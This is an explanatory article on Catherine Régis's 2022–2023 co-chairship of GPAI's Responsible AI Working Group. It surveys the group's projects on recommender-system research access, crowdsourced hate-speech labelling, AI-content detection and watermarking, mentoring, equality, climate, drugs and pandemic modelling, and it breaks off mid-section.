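# Catherine Régis as co-chair of the Global Partnership on AI's working group on responsible AI

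## What is the Global Partnership on AI, and what was Régis's role in it?

The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) is an international body in which governments and independent experts work together on the responsible use of AI. Catherine Régis, a professor of law at the Université de Montréal, co-chaired its Responsible AI Working Group from early 2022 until about the end of 2023. Her co-chair was Raja Chatila, an emeritus professor of robotics, AI and ethics at Sorbonne Université. The group, one of GPAI's four expert groups, wrote reports and ran pilot projects on subjects such as social media, climate change and health, but had no power to make rules.

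### Governments, experts and support centres

GPAI began as a Canadian and French project. According to the French Chamber of Commerce in Singapore's *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*, the two countries issued a joint statement on AI in June 2018, and President Emmanuel Macron announced in October 2019 that centres of expertise in Paris and Montreal would support the new body. The founding governments published their *Joint Statement from founding members* on 15 June 2020. Membership later grew to 28 countries and the European Union. Digital Watch's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* lists the United States, India, Japan, Brazil and Senegal among the members, but not China.

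Under the *Terms of Reference* that GPAI's members approved in Tokyo in November 2022, membership created no legally binding rights or obligations. GPAI's job was to apply existing principles in practical projects. National defence and the drafting of new high-level norms were outside its remit. The principles came from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose Recommendation on AI every new GPAI member had to endorse in substance.

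The governments had final authority and met as the GPAI Council, once a year at ministerial level and three times a year at working level. A Steering Committee with seats for six government representatives and six experts prepared many of the Council's decisions. All the experts belonged to the Multistakeholder Experts Group, which had 150 members in 2023. Most of the work happened in four working groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. GPAI did not pay the experts, so the groups depended on staff at two outside centres. CEIMIA, the Montreal centre of expertise, organised meetings and supported projects for the responsible AI and data governance groups. A Paris centre at Inria, the French computing research institute, did the same for the other two.

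The OECD worked closely with GPAI but was not in charge of it. It housed the GPAI Secretariat, which served the Council and the Steering Committee and was funded by GPAI's members in equal shares. As a permanent observer, the OECD could attend meetings of every GPAI body, and the working groups invited it to take part so that the two organisations would not duplicate work. Even so, the 2022 rules required every GPAI publication to carry a notice that GPAI was "a separate entity from the OECD". In practice, publications carried a notice that the opinions in them did not represent the OECD or its member countries. This arrangement lasted throughout Régis's term and ended when GPAI merged with the OECD's AI work in mid-2024.

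### Régis's appointment, predecessor and successors

Régis came to the post with a Canada Research Chair in health law and policy. She was also a researcher at Mila, the Quebec AI institute in Montreal, and had sat on the scientific committee of the Montreal Declaration, a statement of ethical principles for the development of AI. GPAI's *Responsible Development, Use and Governance of AI Working Group Report* (2020) lists her among the group's 30 original members.

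Régis succeeded Yoshua Bengio, the machine learning researcher who founded Mila. Bengio and Chatila signed the group's first report as co-chairs in November 2020 and GPAI's *Responsible AI Working Group Report* (2021) a year later, when Régis was still an ordinary member. After stepping down, Bengio remained a member and co-led a project on drug discovery. Régis, like Bengio, was based in Montreal, and Chatila stayed on as the French co-chair. Having one Canadian and one French co-chair matched GPAI's origin in the two countries, although the 2022 rules did not reserve either post for either country.

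Sources differ on when Régis was co-chair. Mila announced her appointment on 27 January 2022, in *Catherine Régis coprésidera les travaux du Groupe de travail sur l'IA responsable* (2022), with a term running until 2024. *Catherine Régis*, a biography from CIFAR, the Canadian research organisation that funds one of her chairs, also gives 2022 to 2024. A later Mila profile says she co-chaired the group "from 2021 to 2023". Her start date falls in the weeks between the November 2021 report and the January announcement. If she was chosen in late 2021, that would explain the earlier year, but this is a guess.

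The end of Régis's term as co-chair is harder to date. IVADO, a Montreal AI research consortium, still described her as co-chair on 13 December 2023, in *Catherine Régis appointed to the new position of director of social innovation* (2023), and the working group's own report of that month also lists her as co-chair. Her successors were Francesca Rossi of IBM Research and Amir Banifatemi. On 1 February 2024, Gwenaëlle Le Peuch of CEIMIA wrote that the two were "soon-to-be Co-Chairs" when they led one of the 2023 projects (Le Peuch (2024), in *2023 GPAI Summit*), so the handover most likely took place around the turn of the year. By September 2024, Régis's Science Summit profile described her as an "Expert Member" of the group, and GPAI's last list of participants gives her the same role, with Rossi and Banifatemi as co-chairs.

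Both successors had been involved with the group since 2020, Rossi as a member and Banifatemi as an observer. Under the 2022 rules, each working group elected its own co-chairs by simple majority for one-year terms and could normally re-elect them twice. The two-year term that Mila announced for Régis predates those rules.

### What a co-chair did

In a 2022 interview with Mila, Régis described the job as providing leadership in the group and in GPAI. She expected to suggest new projects, lead the plenary meetings, oversee the composition of the sub-groups and publicise the group's progress. Under the rules, co-chairs also helped edit the annual report of the Multistakeholder Experts Group, and they could attend and comment at enlarged Steering Committee meetings but not vote.

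Co-chairs also had to respond to short-notice requests from governments. After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, the United States asked Inma Martinez, who chaired the Multistakeholder Experts Group, for a quick analysis of what generative AI would change. Martinez called together the working groups' co-chairs and the support centres in January 2023 and proposed an open meeting between experts and governments. It took place on 15 May, according to GPAI's *Multistakeholder Expert Group Annual Report* (2023).

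The working group normally followed a fixed yearly calendar, which GPAI's *Responsible AI Working Group Report* (2022) sets out month by month for Régis's first year. The group met on 13 January to welcome new experts and hear updates on current projects. On 15 February it held a workshop on human rights, governance and global health as themes for the following year. In March the members discussed how to generate ideas and began to write project proposals, which had to fit the priorities of the GPAI Council. They presented the proposals to each other on 6 April, and the group submitted its 2023 work plan on 29 April. Governments then had to approve such a plan. Under rules adopted that November, the Steering Committee combined the working groups' proposals into a single plan, and the Council's working-level meeting approved it.

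The group spent the rest of the year mostly finishing the projects already under way. It met twice in June, and over the summer CEIMIA's coordinator spoke with members one by one about their fields, the projects and GPAI's structure. Meetings in August, September and October combined project updates with expert talks, including one on "technocoloniality". The group held its tenth and last meeting on 15 November and presented its finished reports at the summit in Tokyo on 21 and 22 November.

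The reports that Régis and Chatila presented in Tokyo came from projects that the group, or a separate subgroup on pandemics, had started before Régis became co-chair. The proposals that members wrote in the spring of 2022 led to three new projects in the plan for 2023. The group had noticed that its projects tended to spend a first year defining the problem, a second studying it in depth, and a third on partnerships and practical trials. Régis's term covered the second and third years of the 2021 projects, so she had more opportunity to influence how they continued than whether they existed. The first projects that the group chose with her as co-chair reached the public only at the end of 2023.

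### Who belonged to the group

The working group was about to grow quickly when Régis took it over. It had 30 members from 17 countries in 2020, 35 experts from 20 countries in 2021, and 64 experts from 25 countries, plus 11 observers, in November 2022. Part of the increase came from the pandemic subgroup, which GPAI had set up in July 2020 and merged into the working group in February 2022. Self-nominated experts also joined.

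In 2022, 65% of the responsible AI group's members came from science, 25% from civil society and 10% from industry. Across all four GPAI groups in 2023, 56% of experts came from science, 8% from civil society and 21% from industry. The years differ, but the responsible AI group probably had a larger share of members from civil society and a smaller share from industry than GPAI as a whole. Its few industry members included Jack Clark of Anthropic and Pushmeet Kohli of DeepMind, two companies that build the most advanced AI models. The group acknowledged that it needed a better balance between sectors and more people from the Global South.

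The group's December 2023 report counted 45 people from 26 countries, including observers, and put the share of women at 31%. The group had 75 people a year earlier, because the 2022 figure of 64 excludes 11 observers. GPAI's last published list of participants, in *Working Group on Responsible AI*, no longer includes Bengio, Chatila, Clark or Kohli.

The share of women also appears to have dropped, from 40% in 2022 to 31% in 2023, but the 2022 figure is doubtful. The sentence that gives it, including a promise to work on increasing the share, appears word for word in the 2020 report, written when the group had fewer than half as many members. The 2022 report may have repeated the old figure. If so, the real share was already lower in 2022, and the decline during Régis's second year was smaller than reported.

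### Who speaks in a GPAI report

The working group's reports give the views of its experts, though readers can easily mistake them for the position of 29 governments. Each report opens with a disclaimer. In 2020 and 2021, the disclaimer called the contents the experts' "personal opinions" and distinguished them from the views of their employers, GPAI, the OECD and the member governments. The 2022 version states that the report reflects the experts' own views and adds that GPAI is separate from the OECD.

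Within the group, project leads were mainly responsible for their project's report. Under the 2022 rules, each project was supposed to have at least three leads, all of whom had to approve the result, and every report had to name the experts who had approved it. Governments received drafts for comment, and the Multistakeholder Experts Group reviewed finished work before it went to the Council. The rules on project reports give the co-chairs no separate power of approval.

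A co-chair could also lead a project, as Chatila did with the one on the environment, but Régis is not listed as a lead on any of the four projects in the 2022 report. She and Chatila signed the report's two-page welcome, but it is weak evidence of her own thinking because much of it repeats the welcome that Bengio and Chatila signed the year before. It even repeats a promise to set out the group's broader vision "in 2022", although it appeared in November of that year. Her interviews and publications under her own name are a better guide to what she thought.

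The group said its members acted "with full independence", whether a government had nominated them or they had put themselves forward. The rules partly support this, because experts took part as individuals and did not represent any country or organisation. But each government could nominate up to three experts, and the Council appointed every expert and approved the themes and the yearly plan of projects. Governments therefore had considerable influence over who sat in the group and which questions it studied, but much less over what it concluded.

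## What did the group propose for social media and AI-generated content?

The social media project was already under way when Régis became co-chair. Alistair Knott, a computer scientist at Victoria University of Wellington, and Dino Pedreschi of the University of Pisa led it, and Susan Leavy of University College Dublin later joined them. They first asked how platforms' algorithms affect users, then who should define harmful content and how people could recognise text and images made by AI.

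### Why the project wanted access to companies' experiments

A recommender system chooses what each user of a platform sees, based on what that user has engaged with before. In 2022, GPAI compared it to a personalised newspaper editor. Knott and Pedreschi worried that the way these systems learn might lead users towards harmful content. A user who lingers on an angry post may get more angry posts, and each further click counts as evidence that the user wants them.

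This loop is hard to study from outside the platform. If someone watches more and more extreme videos, the system may have steered them to those videos, or they may have searched for them. Researchers can set up fake accounts and record what the platform recommends, but this doesn't show how real people react. Companies deal with the problem by running A/B tests, giving randomly chosen groups of users different versions of the system and comparing what the groups do.

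Suppose a platform picks 200,000 users at random and randomly assigns half of them to a version of its recommender that gives less weight to clicks. The other half keep the current version. After eight weeks, 1,200 users with the current version (1.2%) have opened extremist content, against 900 with the new one (0.9%). Chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.05 percentage points between groups of this size, so a gap of 0.3 points is very unlikely to be luck. Because of the random assignment, both groups should contain about the same share of people who were already looking for such material, so the recommender is the likely cause of the difference.

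In its 2021 report, the project reviewed the possible methods and concluded that the companies' own methods were the best available. Outsiders cannot use them because only the platform can change what its users see. The project therefore proposed that companies use these methods to answer questions of public interest.

A/B tests are well suited to measuring effects on individual users, but less suited to measuring effects on society. If a recommender makes political debate angrier for everyone, it affects people in both test groups, and comparing the groups will miss much of the effect. The project concerned political opinion as well as individual behaviour, so A/B tests could cover only part of it.

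### From a proposed study to European law

The 2021 proposal was for a fact-finding study of terrorist and violent extremist content. Knott and Pedreschi chose this area because companies and governments were already discussing it in the Christchurch Call, which New Zealand and France launched after the 2019 mosque shootings in Christchurch, and in the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry-founded body. The project argued that such a study could produce useful facts without compromising users' rights or companies' intellectual property.

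The project spent the following year looking for a company willing to try it, often with governments as go-betweens. At the Christchurch Call summit in September 2022, the United States and New Zealand announced a pilot with Twitter, Microsoft and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. The pilot centred on privacy-enhancing technologies, which let outsiders analyse a company's data without seeing the records.

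The project team welcomed the scheme but did not think software would be enough. Companies had mostly sent lawyers and policy staff to the talks, although the questions were about technical systems. The team wanted engineers to join immediately, under non-disclosure agreements, and work out possible pilots for the lawyers to check. It also suggested that an independent regulator, sitting between companies and governments, could coordinate such pilots in the long run.

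Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, a month after the announcement. In its November report, the working group still looked forward to working with the company. GPAI's archive lists no later report devoted to the pilot's results, so the group's publications contain little evidence that it succeeded.

The project then turned to an approach that did not depend on companies' goodwill. The archive includes a policy brief on how the European Union's Digital Services Act could support a "public science" of platforms' effects on society. Article 40 of that law lets approved researchers studying systemic risks request data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission adopted detailed rules for these requests in July 2025, and the rules took effect that October. Their preamble includes A/B test results as an example of data researchers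 may request.

That is close to what the project had wanted since 2021, but an important gap is that the rules cover data a platform holds without giving researchers a general right to have it run a new experiment. If a company has never tested how its recommender affects exposure to extremist content, there may be no result to request. Platforms can also ask a regulator to amend a request that would expose trade secrets or create security risks. The EU had already written researcher access into law in 2022, so any influence the project had was on how the EU put it into practice.

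### Letting the public label harmful content

Platforms also use AI to find posts they may want to remove. A harmful content classifier learns from examples that people have labelled, so the labels effectively determine what counts as harmful. Each company builds its own set of examples in private. The project's paper *Crowdsourcing annotations for harmful content classifiers* (Chakraborti, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2024) objected that companies therefore apply different definitions, that the public cannot see how they chose them, and that building separate sets wastes effort. It proposed a single shared set for each region, labelled by a representative sample of its residents.

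The labels are actions, not types of content. Annotators decide whether a platform should remove a post, show it to fewer people ("downrank"), leave it alone, or show it to more people ("uprank"), so they have to weigh free speech against harm each time. When annotators disagree, the classifier can learn how they split instead of only the majority view, and a platform could then moderate disputed posts more gently. Laws on illegal content would still take precedence. Chakraborti and colleagues compared the annotators to a jury, which applies general rules to particular cases.

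The project tested the idea on political hate speech in India, where online hatred has often led to violence. In 2023, ten annotators labelled 1,007 tweets from a national and a state election. The conference paper *Towards a crowdsourced framework for online hate speech moderation* presented this stage as a proof of concept. In 2024, 17 annotators labelled another 333 tweets, 25 compared tweets in pairs, and 20 labelled 355 political memes. Some people took part in more than one of these studies.

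Annotators often disagreed. They were unanimous on only 39 of 318 tweets, not counting another 15 that most of them had marked as unclassifiable. On 109 tweets, at least one person chose "remove" and another chose "uprank", the opposite ends of the four-step scale. The same happened with 207 of 346 memes. These numbers probably overstate the disagreement, because one unusual answer among a dozen or more is enough to put a tweet in the most disputed category. Memes also had more chances of an outlier, since each had 20 annotators, while tweets had between 11 and 17.

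The researchers then trained three small language models, first on 7,553 tweets from HASOC, a public collection of hate speech and offensive content in Indian and other languages, and then on the pilot's labels. The table gives the share of posts each model classified correctly.

| Model | HASOC only, tested on HASOC | With pilot labels, four actions | With pilot labels, two categories |
|---|---|---|---|
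| RoBERTa | 86.0% | 78.4% | 81.5% |
| ALBERT | 88.7% | 74.1% | 78.6% |
| DistilBERT | 86.0% | 72.4% | 77.6% |

The two-category version merged "remove" with "downrank", and "leave alone" with "uprank". All three models did worse on the pilot's data than on HASOC. Chakraborti and colleagues expected this because their dataset was much smaller and used different labels. They called the results promising.

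However, this comparison cannot show how much the public's labels helped, because the models were tested on different posts and the report does not show how a model trained only on HASOC would have done on the pilot's tweets. The scores also measure whether a model picked the right label, so they do not test the more original idea of predicting how divided people would be.

The paired comparisons were meant to show how far a platform should downrank a post. Annotators saw two tweets and chose the more hateful one. The researchers turned these choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each tweet a strength, θ. The probability that annotators choose tweet *i* over tweet *j* is θᵢ / (θᵢ + θⱼ), so they should choose a tweet with strength 3 over one with strength 1 three times out of four.

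This worked only when annotators compared each tweet many times. For ten tweets compared in every possible pairing, the scores had a correlation of 0.64 with the earlier labels, where 1 would be a perfect match. For the larger set, in which most tweets appeared in only one or a few pairs, the correlation was 0.02. A different version of the model reached 0.92, but it used the earlier labels as its starting point, so a close match was almost guaranteed. Chakraborti and colleagues pointed this out and planned to ask experts for independent ratings.

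The annotators were also far from representative of India. Of the 17 who labelled tweets in 2024, ten were from West Bengal, five were women, and all listed university-level education. Chakraborti and colleagues described the work as a pilot for developing tools and methods. They concluded that a larger study of tweets was justified, but that memes needed more pilot work first. The pilot shows that the labelling process can run, but not yet that a representative public would produce a classifier that platforms could use, or that any platform would adopt it.

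### Releasing AI models only with a detection tool

ChatGPT's release led the project to take up AI-generated content as well. In July 2023, two months after GPAI's open meeting with governments on generative AI, the group published its most specific proposal for a law. Governments would require every state-of-the-art foundation model (a large general-purpose model such as the one behind ChatGPT) to have a detection mechanism before its public release.

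Knott, Pedreschi, Chatila and colleagues also published the argument in a journal that year, as *Generative AI models should include detection mechanisms as a condition for public release*. Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, were co-authors, but Régis was not. Under their proposal, a company would have to show that its detection tool was reliable and make it available to the public. Anyone could then submit a text or image to check whether the company's model had produced all or part of it.

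The maker of a model is best placed to detect the model's output, because it controls how that output is produced. It could add a watermark, which is a hidden statistical pattern. In a common design for text, a secret key divides the possible next words into two halves at each step, and the model is made to choose more often from one of them. In 200 words, ordinary writing would use about 100 from the favoured half, so a text that uses 140 almost certainly carries the watermark. The company could also log everything its model produces and search the log for close matches, though the log would contain a great deal of users' private material.

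Paraphrasing is an obvious way to evade such tools. In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, Krishna and colleagues (2023) used one AI model to reword the output of others. After the rewording, DetectGPT, a leading detector, caught 4.6% of the AI text, down from 70.3%. Searching a log of the models' past outputs found 80% to 97% of the reworded texts, while wrongly flagging 1% of human ones. This supports the proposal's claim that detection is technically feasible, at least for companies that run their models on their own servers.

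Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are harder to regulate. The developer has no log of what people do with their copies, and users can often switch off a watermark or train it away. A legal condition on release could still affect the many people who use commercial chatbots, but it would do much less to stop a determined propagandist, who can choose a model without a working watermark.

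False positives matter most when a detector's result can lead to punishment. Suppose students hand in 10,000 essays, 1,000 of them written by AI, and a detector catches 90% of the AI essays but also flags 1% of the human ones. It would flag 900 AI essays and 90 human ones, so about one accusation in eleven would be false. A watermark can have a far lower false positive rate, which is a good reason to prefer it to software that relies on writing style.

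### Did the proposal become law?

GPAI later wrote that the project's 2023 work "was influential in the development of the EU AI Act" and in the G7's Hiroshima process on advanced AI. A related provision in the final Act, Article 50, requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-generated. The marking must be effective and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". Exceptions include tools that only help with standard editing.

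The Act is weaker than the proposal. It does not make proof of a reliable detector a separate condition of release, and Article 50 does not explicitly require a free public tool. The first draft of a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in December 2025, did ask companies to offer free detection.

The timing is consistent with some influence but does not prove it. The European Parliament adopted its negotiating position in June 2023, a month before the group published its paper, so the paper cannot have shaped that vote, though the experts' earlier conversations might have. Negotiators agreed on the final text in December. By then, the idea had many other supporters. China had required labels on some AI-generated content since January 2023, and leading American companies had promised the White House in July that they would develop watermarking or similar systems. Any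 influence the group had was probably one of several, and in its statement, GPAI does not name any clause that its experts changed.

The marking duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed giving systems already on the market until February 2027 to comply.

It remains doubtful that marks can survive deliberate attack. *UnMarker* (Kassis and Hengartner, 2025) describes a tool that damages image watermarks without access to the detector or knowledge of the scheme. After an attack, even the most robust type tested was detected at most 43% of the time. Such watermarks can still identify content that nobody has tried to disguise, which probably includes most of what people make with commercial tools. They are much less useful against deliberate deception, where detection is most urgent, and a missing mark is not evidence that a person made the content.

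According to CEIMIA's *2023 GPAI Summit project retrospective*, the next phase of the group's work was to develop and deploy watermarking or other techniques, and the project would cover recommender systems, classifiers and foundation models in 2024. The reports GPAI lists for that year include the Indian update and the brief on the Digital Services Act, but none has "detection" in its title.

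## What did the group's work on deployment, equality, climate and health produce?

Outside social media, the group mainly produced advice and prototypes. It mentored small AI teams, recommended laws on equality, proposed a way to measure AI's environmental footprint, argued for public funding of neglected drugs and built a combined pandemic model. A Canadian public agency partly funded the mentoring, and a Mexican state government participated in it. There is much less evidence that anyone acted on the group's other work.

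The group's smaller projects included a procurement sandbox, which is a controlled setting for testing how public bodies buy AI. The group also worked with the data governance group on a 2024 study of how to make governments' own algorithms transparent, with case studies from Chile, the EU and the UK.

### Mentoring AI teams as they expanded

The Scaling Responsible AI Solutions project paired expert mentors with teams facing problems in expanding the use of their AI systems. A system that works well for its first users may fail in a new country. For example, a weather model trained on one region's records will be unreliable in a different climate unless it gets local data. The laws may also differ, and any bias in the system will affect more people.

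Twenty-three teams from 15 countries applied to the first round in 2023. The project chose five, which attended three workshops with mentors. In the second round, 42 teams applied and 21 took part, 13 of them in a separate African track (Howson, 2024, *Scaling Responsible AI Solutions*). Canada's International Development Research Centre, a public body that funds research in developing countries, paid for that track. Between June and November, the teams had six formal sessions with their mentors. Each team chose a pressing problem and wrote a plan with concrete steps, a timetable and measures of progress.

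The other eight teams formed the "global" track, but five of them came from Poland, two from India and one from Mexico. Only eleven teams had applied for the track, so the project had little choice. The project's findings are therefore weak evidence about the problems of AI developers in general.

Migam, one of the Polish teams, was a Warsaw company that provides sign-language translation by video. It was developing an AI avatar to translate between several languages and sign languages. The training videos had to show faces, because facial expressions carry part of the meaning in sign language. Migam already had rules to protect its users' data, but the mentoring drew attention to the people in the training videos. Charities and other non-profits had supplied much of the footage without proper agreements with those people. Taking videos from YouTube also raised copyright problems.

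Migam and its mentors responded with a plan for a "data clean room". Software would break the videos into small units, turn these into lists of numbers and train the model on the numbers. Migam would discard the raw footage. A filter would select only online videos whose Creative Commons licences allowed this reuse.

The plan would reduce the amount of personal video that Migam keeps, but it may not make the data anonymous. Face recognition also turns faces into lists of numbers, so Migam would need to test whether its own numbers could still identify someone. Later processing does not make up for a lack of consent at the start. Migam intended to carry out the plan after the mentoring ended, so there were no results yet.

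Some teams had more basic gaps. Agent Analytics, an Indian company, had built AI agents to check whether other AI agents were fair and protected privacy. The mentors objected that safeguards in the company's platform could not guarantee that each customer would use it responsibly, and that the company had treated privacy mainly as a cybersecurity issue. They could not evaluate how the tool explained its decisions because the company was seeking a patent on the method.

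After the first round, the project recommended rewarding safety over speed and allowing unsafe projects to fail, because the market often does the opposite. A company that launches early can win customers and investors while a more careful competitor is still testing. Funders make this worse if they judge projects only by how fast they grow.

The second round added three findings. Teams in poorer countries had less access to data, computing power and technical skills. Developers and users generally knew about privacy and accuracy but knew less about consent, labour conditions or local culture. Many teams also looked for technical fixes to problems that required talking to the people affected. Howson recommended that teams include the cost of responsible development in their first budgets and funding applications. Howson also recommended that governments create dedicated AI regulators and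 consider compulsory registration for AI developers. Registration could make oversight easier, but it would add to the costs of the small companies that the project was meant to help.

The evidence that mentoring worked comes mostly from the teams and the project itself. The team behind Delia, a health chatbot in Burkina Faso, described the effect as transformative, but no one compared the mentored teams with similar teams that had no mentors. A committee of GPAI experts was supposed to check whether the teams carried out their plans, but GPAI's archive lists no report of the committee's findings.

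The Mexican state of Jalisco is the clearest case of a government working with the project. It was developing a system to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The state has about 50 retina specialists for the about 500,000 people who need a yearly check. Jalisco had started the work on its own, so the mentoring may have improved the system but did not prompt it.

### Making equality a legal duty

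Régis was more directly involved in the gender and diversity project. In the acknowledgements of *Policy Guide for Implementing Transformative AI Policy Recommendations*, Hellegren Létourneau names her among the people who first proposed the project and the members of its advisory group. Paola Ricaurte Quijano of Tecnológico de Monterrey and Benjamin Prud'homme of Mila led the project.

The project team began by reviewing published research, interviewing people from marginalised groups and studying existing initiatives. It then held consultations in five regions, with help from the partner organisations Derechos Digitales, Research ICT Africa and Data-Pop Alliance. The final report and the policy guide came out in November 2024, almost a year after Régis stopped being co-chair.

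The report's central idea is substantive equality. Formal equality means applying the same rule to everyone, while substantive equality also takes account of the barriers people face. For example, an employer might ask all applicants to record a spoken interview, which software then scores. The rule is the same for everyone, but it shuts out many deaf applicants. Under substantive equality, the employer would have to change the process.

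The report makes 14 recommendations to governments, which together cover the whole life of an AI system. For example, before a public agency adopted an algorithm to decide who gets housing benefit, it would have to assess the risks to human rights, and the people affected would have a legal right to take part in deciding whether to adopt it. Once the algorithm was running, people would have a right to information about it. If it discriminated, a public equality body could bring a case itself, and claimants would face a lighter burden of proof.

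The burden of proof matters because an applicant can rarely see how an algorithm reached its decision. Suppose a lender approves 60% of men and 45% of women with similar incomes and debts. A woman it rejects can show the gap but may be unable to prove its cause. If the law shifts the burden at that point, the lender has to show that it had a legitimate reason. Companies can object that they would have to defend gaps with innocent causes in court, but without some shift, the applicant has to prove the cause with much less information than the company has.

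The report also recommends that governments permit the processing of "special categories" of data, such as ethnicity, health or disability. An organisation that does not know which applicants are disabled cannot easily check whether its system rejects them more often. But collecting these details conflicts with privacy, since a database of them could leak or be used to discriminate. The EU's AI Act already allows such processing under strict conditions, to find and correct bias in high-risk systems.

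Hellegren Létourneau's guide turns the recommendations into eight steps, numbered 0 to 7, with a checklist for each. Officials first identify the groups that a policy could affect and bring them into a committee. They then set goals, examine which rights are at risk and help people take part. The later steps cover design, changes to the law and monitoring. The guide also advises governments to pay participants for their time, budget for sign-language and Indigenous-language interpreters, and send easy-to-read material before meetings.

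The report reached a fairly wide audience. Research ICT Africa's announcement, *Mila, CEIMIA and GPAI launch report and policy guide on gender equality* (2024), called it the most comprehensive policy report to date on the subject, though the organization had worked on the project. Future of Good's article *Robust regulatory frameworks needed to safeguard equity as AI systems proliferate* covered the report and quoted Ricaurte Quijano. The website of the UN's Internet Governance Forum hosts GPAI's summary, *Towards Substantive Equality in Artificial Intelligence*. The report also became teaching material at the African School on Internet Governance, in Moyo's slides *Towards Substantive Equality in Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

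None of this means that a government adopted the recommendations. The AI Act requires some users of high-risk systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights, but the EU passed it months before the report came out. In 2025, the European Commission moved away from the recommendation on the burden of proof when it dropped a proposed AI liability directive that would have made some claims easier to prove. A post on the OECD's AI policy site described equality as one of the areas of AI governance with the least investment.

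### Measuring AI's environmental footprint

Chatila led the climate project with Nicolas Miailhe and Lee Tiedrich. Its most technical product was a framework for measuring AI's environmental effects, which the group's experts and the OECD published in November 2022.

The framework separates direct from indirect effects. Direct effects come from making, transporting, running and disposing of the computing equipment. They are mostly harmful, because the equipment uses energy, water and raw materials. Indirect effects come from what people do with AI, and can be helpful or harmful. For example, software may cut emissions by balancing an electricity grid, or raise them by persuading people to buy more.

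Indirect effects are much harder to measure. A data centre's operator can read its electricity meter, but nobody can directly observe how much power a grid would have used without AI. An owner might measure that a system uses 2 gigawatt-hours a year and claim that it saves 30, but the claimed saving depends on an assumption about what would have happened otherwise, so the evidence for it can be weak.

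The experts identified five gaps, as GPAI summarised them in 2022:

1. There were no agreed standards for measuring sustainable AI.
2. Too few organisations collected data on AI's environmental effects.
3. It was hard to separate AI from other computing.
4. Measurements concentrated on energy and emissions during operation and neglected other effects.
5. Transparency and equity needed to improve everywhere.

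The gap in standards has narrowed somewhat. In 2024, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC adopted a formula for the carbon intensity of software:

carbon intensity = (E × I + M) / R

E is the electricity used, I is the emissions per unit of electricity, M is the software's share of emissions from making the hardware, and R is the amount of work done. If 1,000 chatbot answers take 0.3 kilowatt-hours at 400 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, and their share of the hardware emissions adds 30 grams, the total is 150 grams, or 0.15 grams per answer. The formula does not cover water or minerals, and Howson's report still called for standard environmental assessments of AI in November 2024.

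More data is also available. EU rules require larger data centres to report their energy and water use, and since August 2025 the AI Act has required makers of general-purpose models to document energy consumption. Model makers must give this information to regulators on request but do not have to publish it, so the Act has done less for public transparency.

Some companies have begun to measure effects beyond energy. In 2025, the French company Mistral estimated that a one-page answer from its assistant used 45 millilitres of water, and Google estimated 0.26 millilitres for a typical text prompt to Gemini. Mistral counted water use across the life cycle, while Google counted water for cooling its data centres, so the roughly 170-fold difference does not mean that Mistral's system is that much more wasteful. Common standards would make such estimates easier to compare.

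Progress on separating AI from other computing has been slower. Many data centres run both, and outsiders still have to estimate AI's share. Equity has probably improved least, since a town with little water cannot learn from a company's global average how much its local data centre will use.

The climate project also produced recommendations for governments in 2021 and a report on biodiversity in 2022, both aimed at people who might use AI. The report found that most conservation projects used AI to do existing work on a larger scale, such as identifying species in photographs. It argued that AI could not fix the political and financial causes of biodiversity loss.

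The project team also wrote a self-assessment for electricity companies, covering their opportunities to use AI, staff skills, data, computing infrastructure and governance. It planned to publish similar booklets on transport, agriculture and foundation industries within months. Instead, those sectors appeared two years later as case studies in a general guide, which the OECD's *Responsible AI Working Group* lists among the reports of December 2024. The team had hoped to work with the UN-backed scientific panels on climate and biodiversity, but GPAI's archive lists no joint publication with either.

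The footprint framework reached a larger audience than most of the group's work because the OECD co-wrote it. But no government or company is known to have adopted it as a rule, and the new EU requirements are not evidence that it had any influence. In its own summaries of its reports, GPAI credits only the social media project with influencing legislation.

### Funding drugs that companies neglect

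Alice Oh, a computer scientist at KAIST in South Korea, and Yoshua Bengio led the project on drug discovery. AI can help researchers choose which molecules to test, but it does not make an unprofitable drug profitable. New antibiotics, for example, have low sales because doctors try to use them sparingly to keep bacteria from becoming resistant.

Oh and Bengio's project combined support for AI with changes to how governments pay for drugs, because AI alone might not make an antibiotic profitable. For example, a company might expect to spend $800 million developing an antibiotic and earn $300 million from it. If AI cut the cost to $600 million, the company would still lose money. A government payment of $400 million on approval would then make the drug profitable.

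It recommended that governments fund academic research on diseases that attract too little private investment, and help laboratories turn prototypes into tools that industry can use. Governments should provide financial incentives where a promising drug would not repay the cost of clinical trials. They should also coordinate these policies across borders and secure low prices in poorer countries. A new or existing international non-profit would manage jointly funded projects from discovery to delivery.

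The project then asked governments, companies, health organisations and investors for their views. Public bodies were interested in drug-resistant infections, and the G7 countries generally agreed on managing such priorities together. Companies liked open data in principle but said the available data was often out of date or unsuitable, so they had to create their own. Venture capital firms wanted returns sooner than drug development usually provides. Others pointed out that poorer countries often supplied data without sharing in the benefits.

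This feedback is a stronger argument for public money than for a new organisation. Respondents also said that international health agencies tended to be cautious and bureaucratic, and a new agency could easily develop the same problems. Using an existing body would be quicker. CARB-X, an international non-profit partnership, has funded early work on antibiotics since 2016.

Some governments have adopted similar policies. In the best-known example, England's health service began paying fixed annual fees for two antibiotics in July 2022, but the group cannot take credit for this because the project published its final proposals three months later. No government is known to have set up a programme in response to the proposals. The archive lists no report from the project after October 2022, so it apparently never reached the practical trials that the group had expected in a project's third year.

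### Combining pandemic models

The pandemic project, led by Michael O'Sullivan of the University of Auckland and Margarita Sordo of Harvard Medical School, began by cataloguing AI tools for fighting COVID-19. Many modelled the effects of non-pharmaceutical measures such as masks, testing, home isolation and border controls. Different teams had built these models for different countries, often without sharing data. The project brought several teams together to combine their models.

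A model of an epidemic contains numbers that its makers have to estimate, such as how easily an infected person passes on the virus. They calibrate the model by adjusting these numbers until its results match what happened. If each team does this alone, two models may match the same outbreak with different assumptions about the virus.

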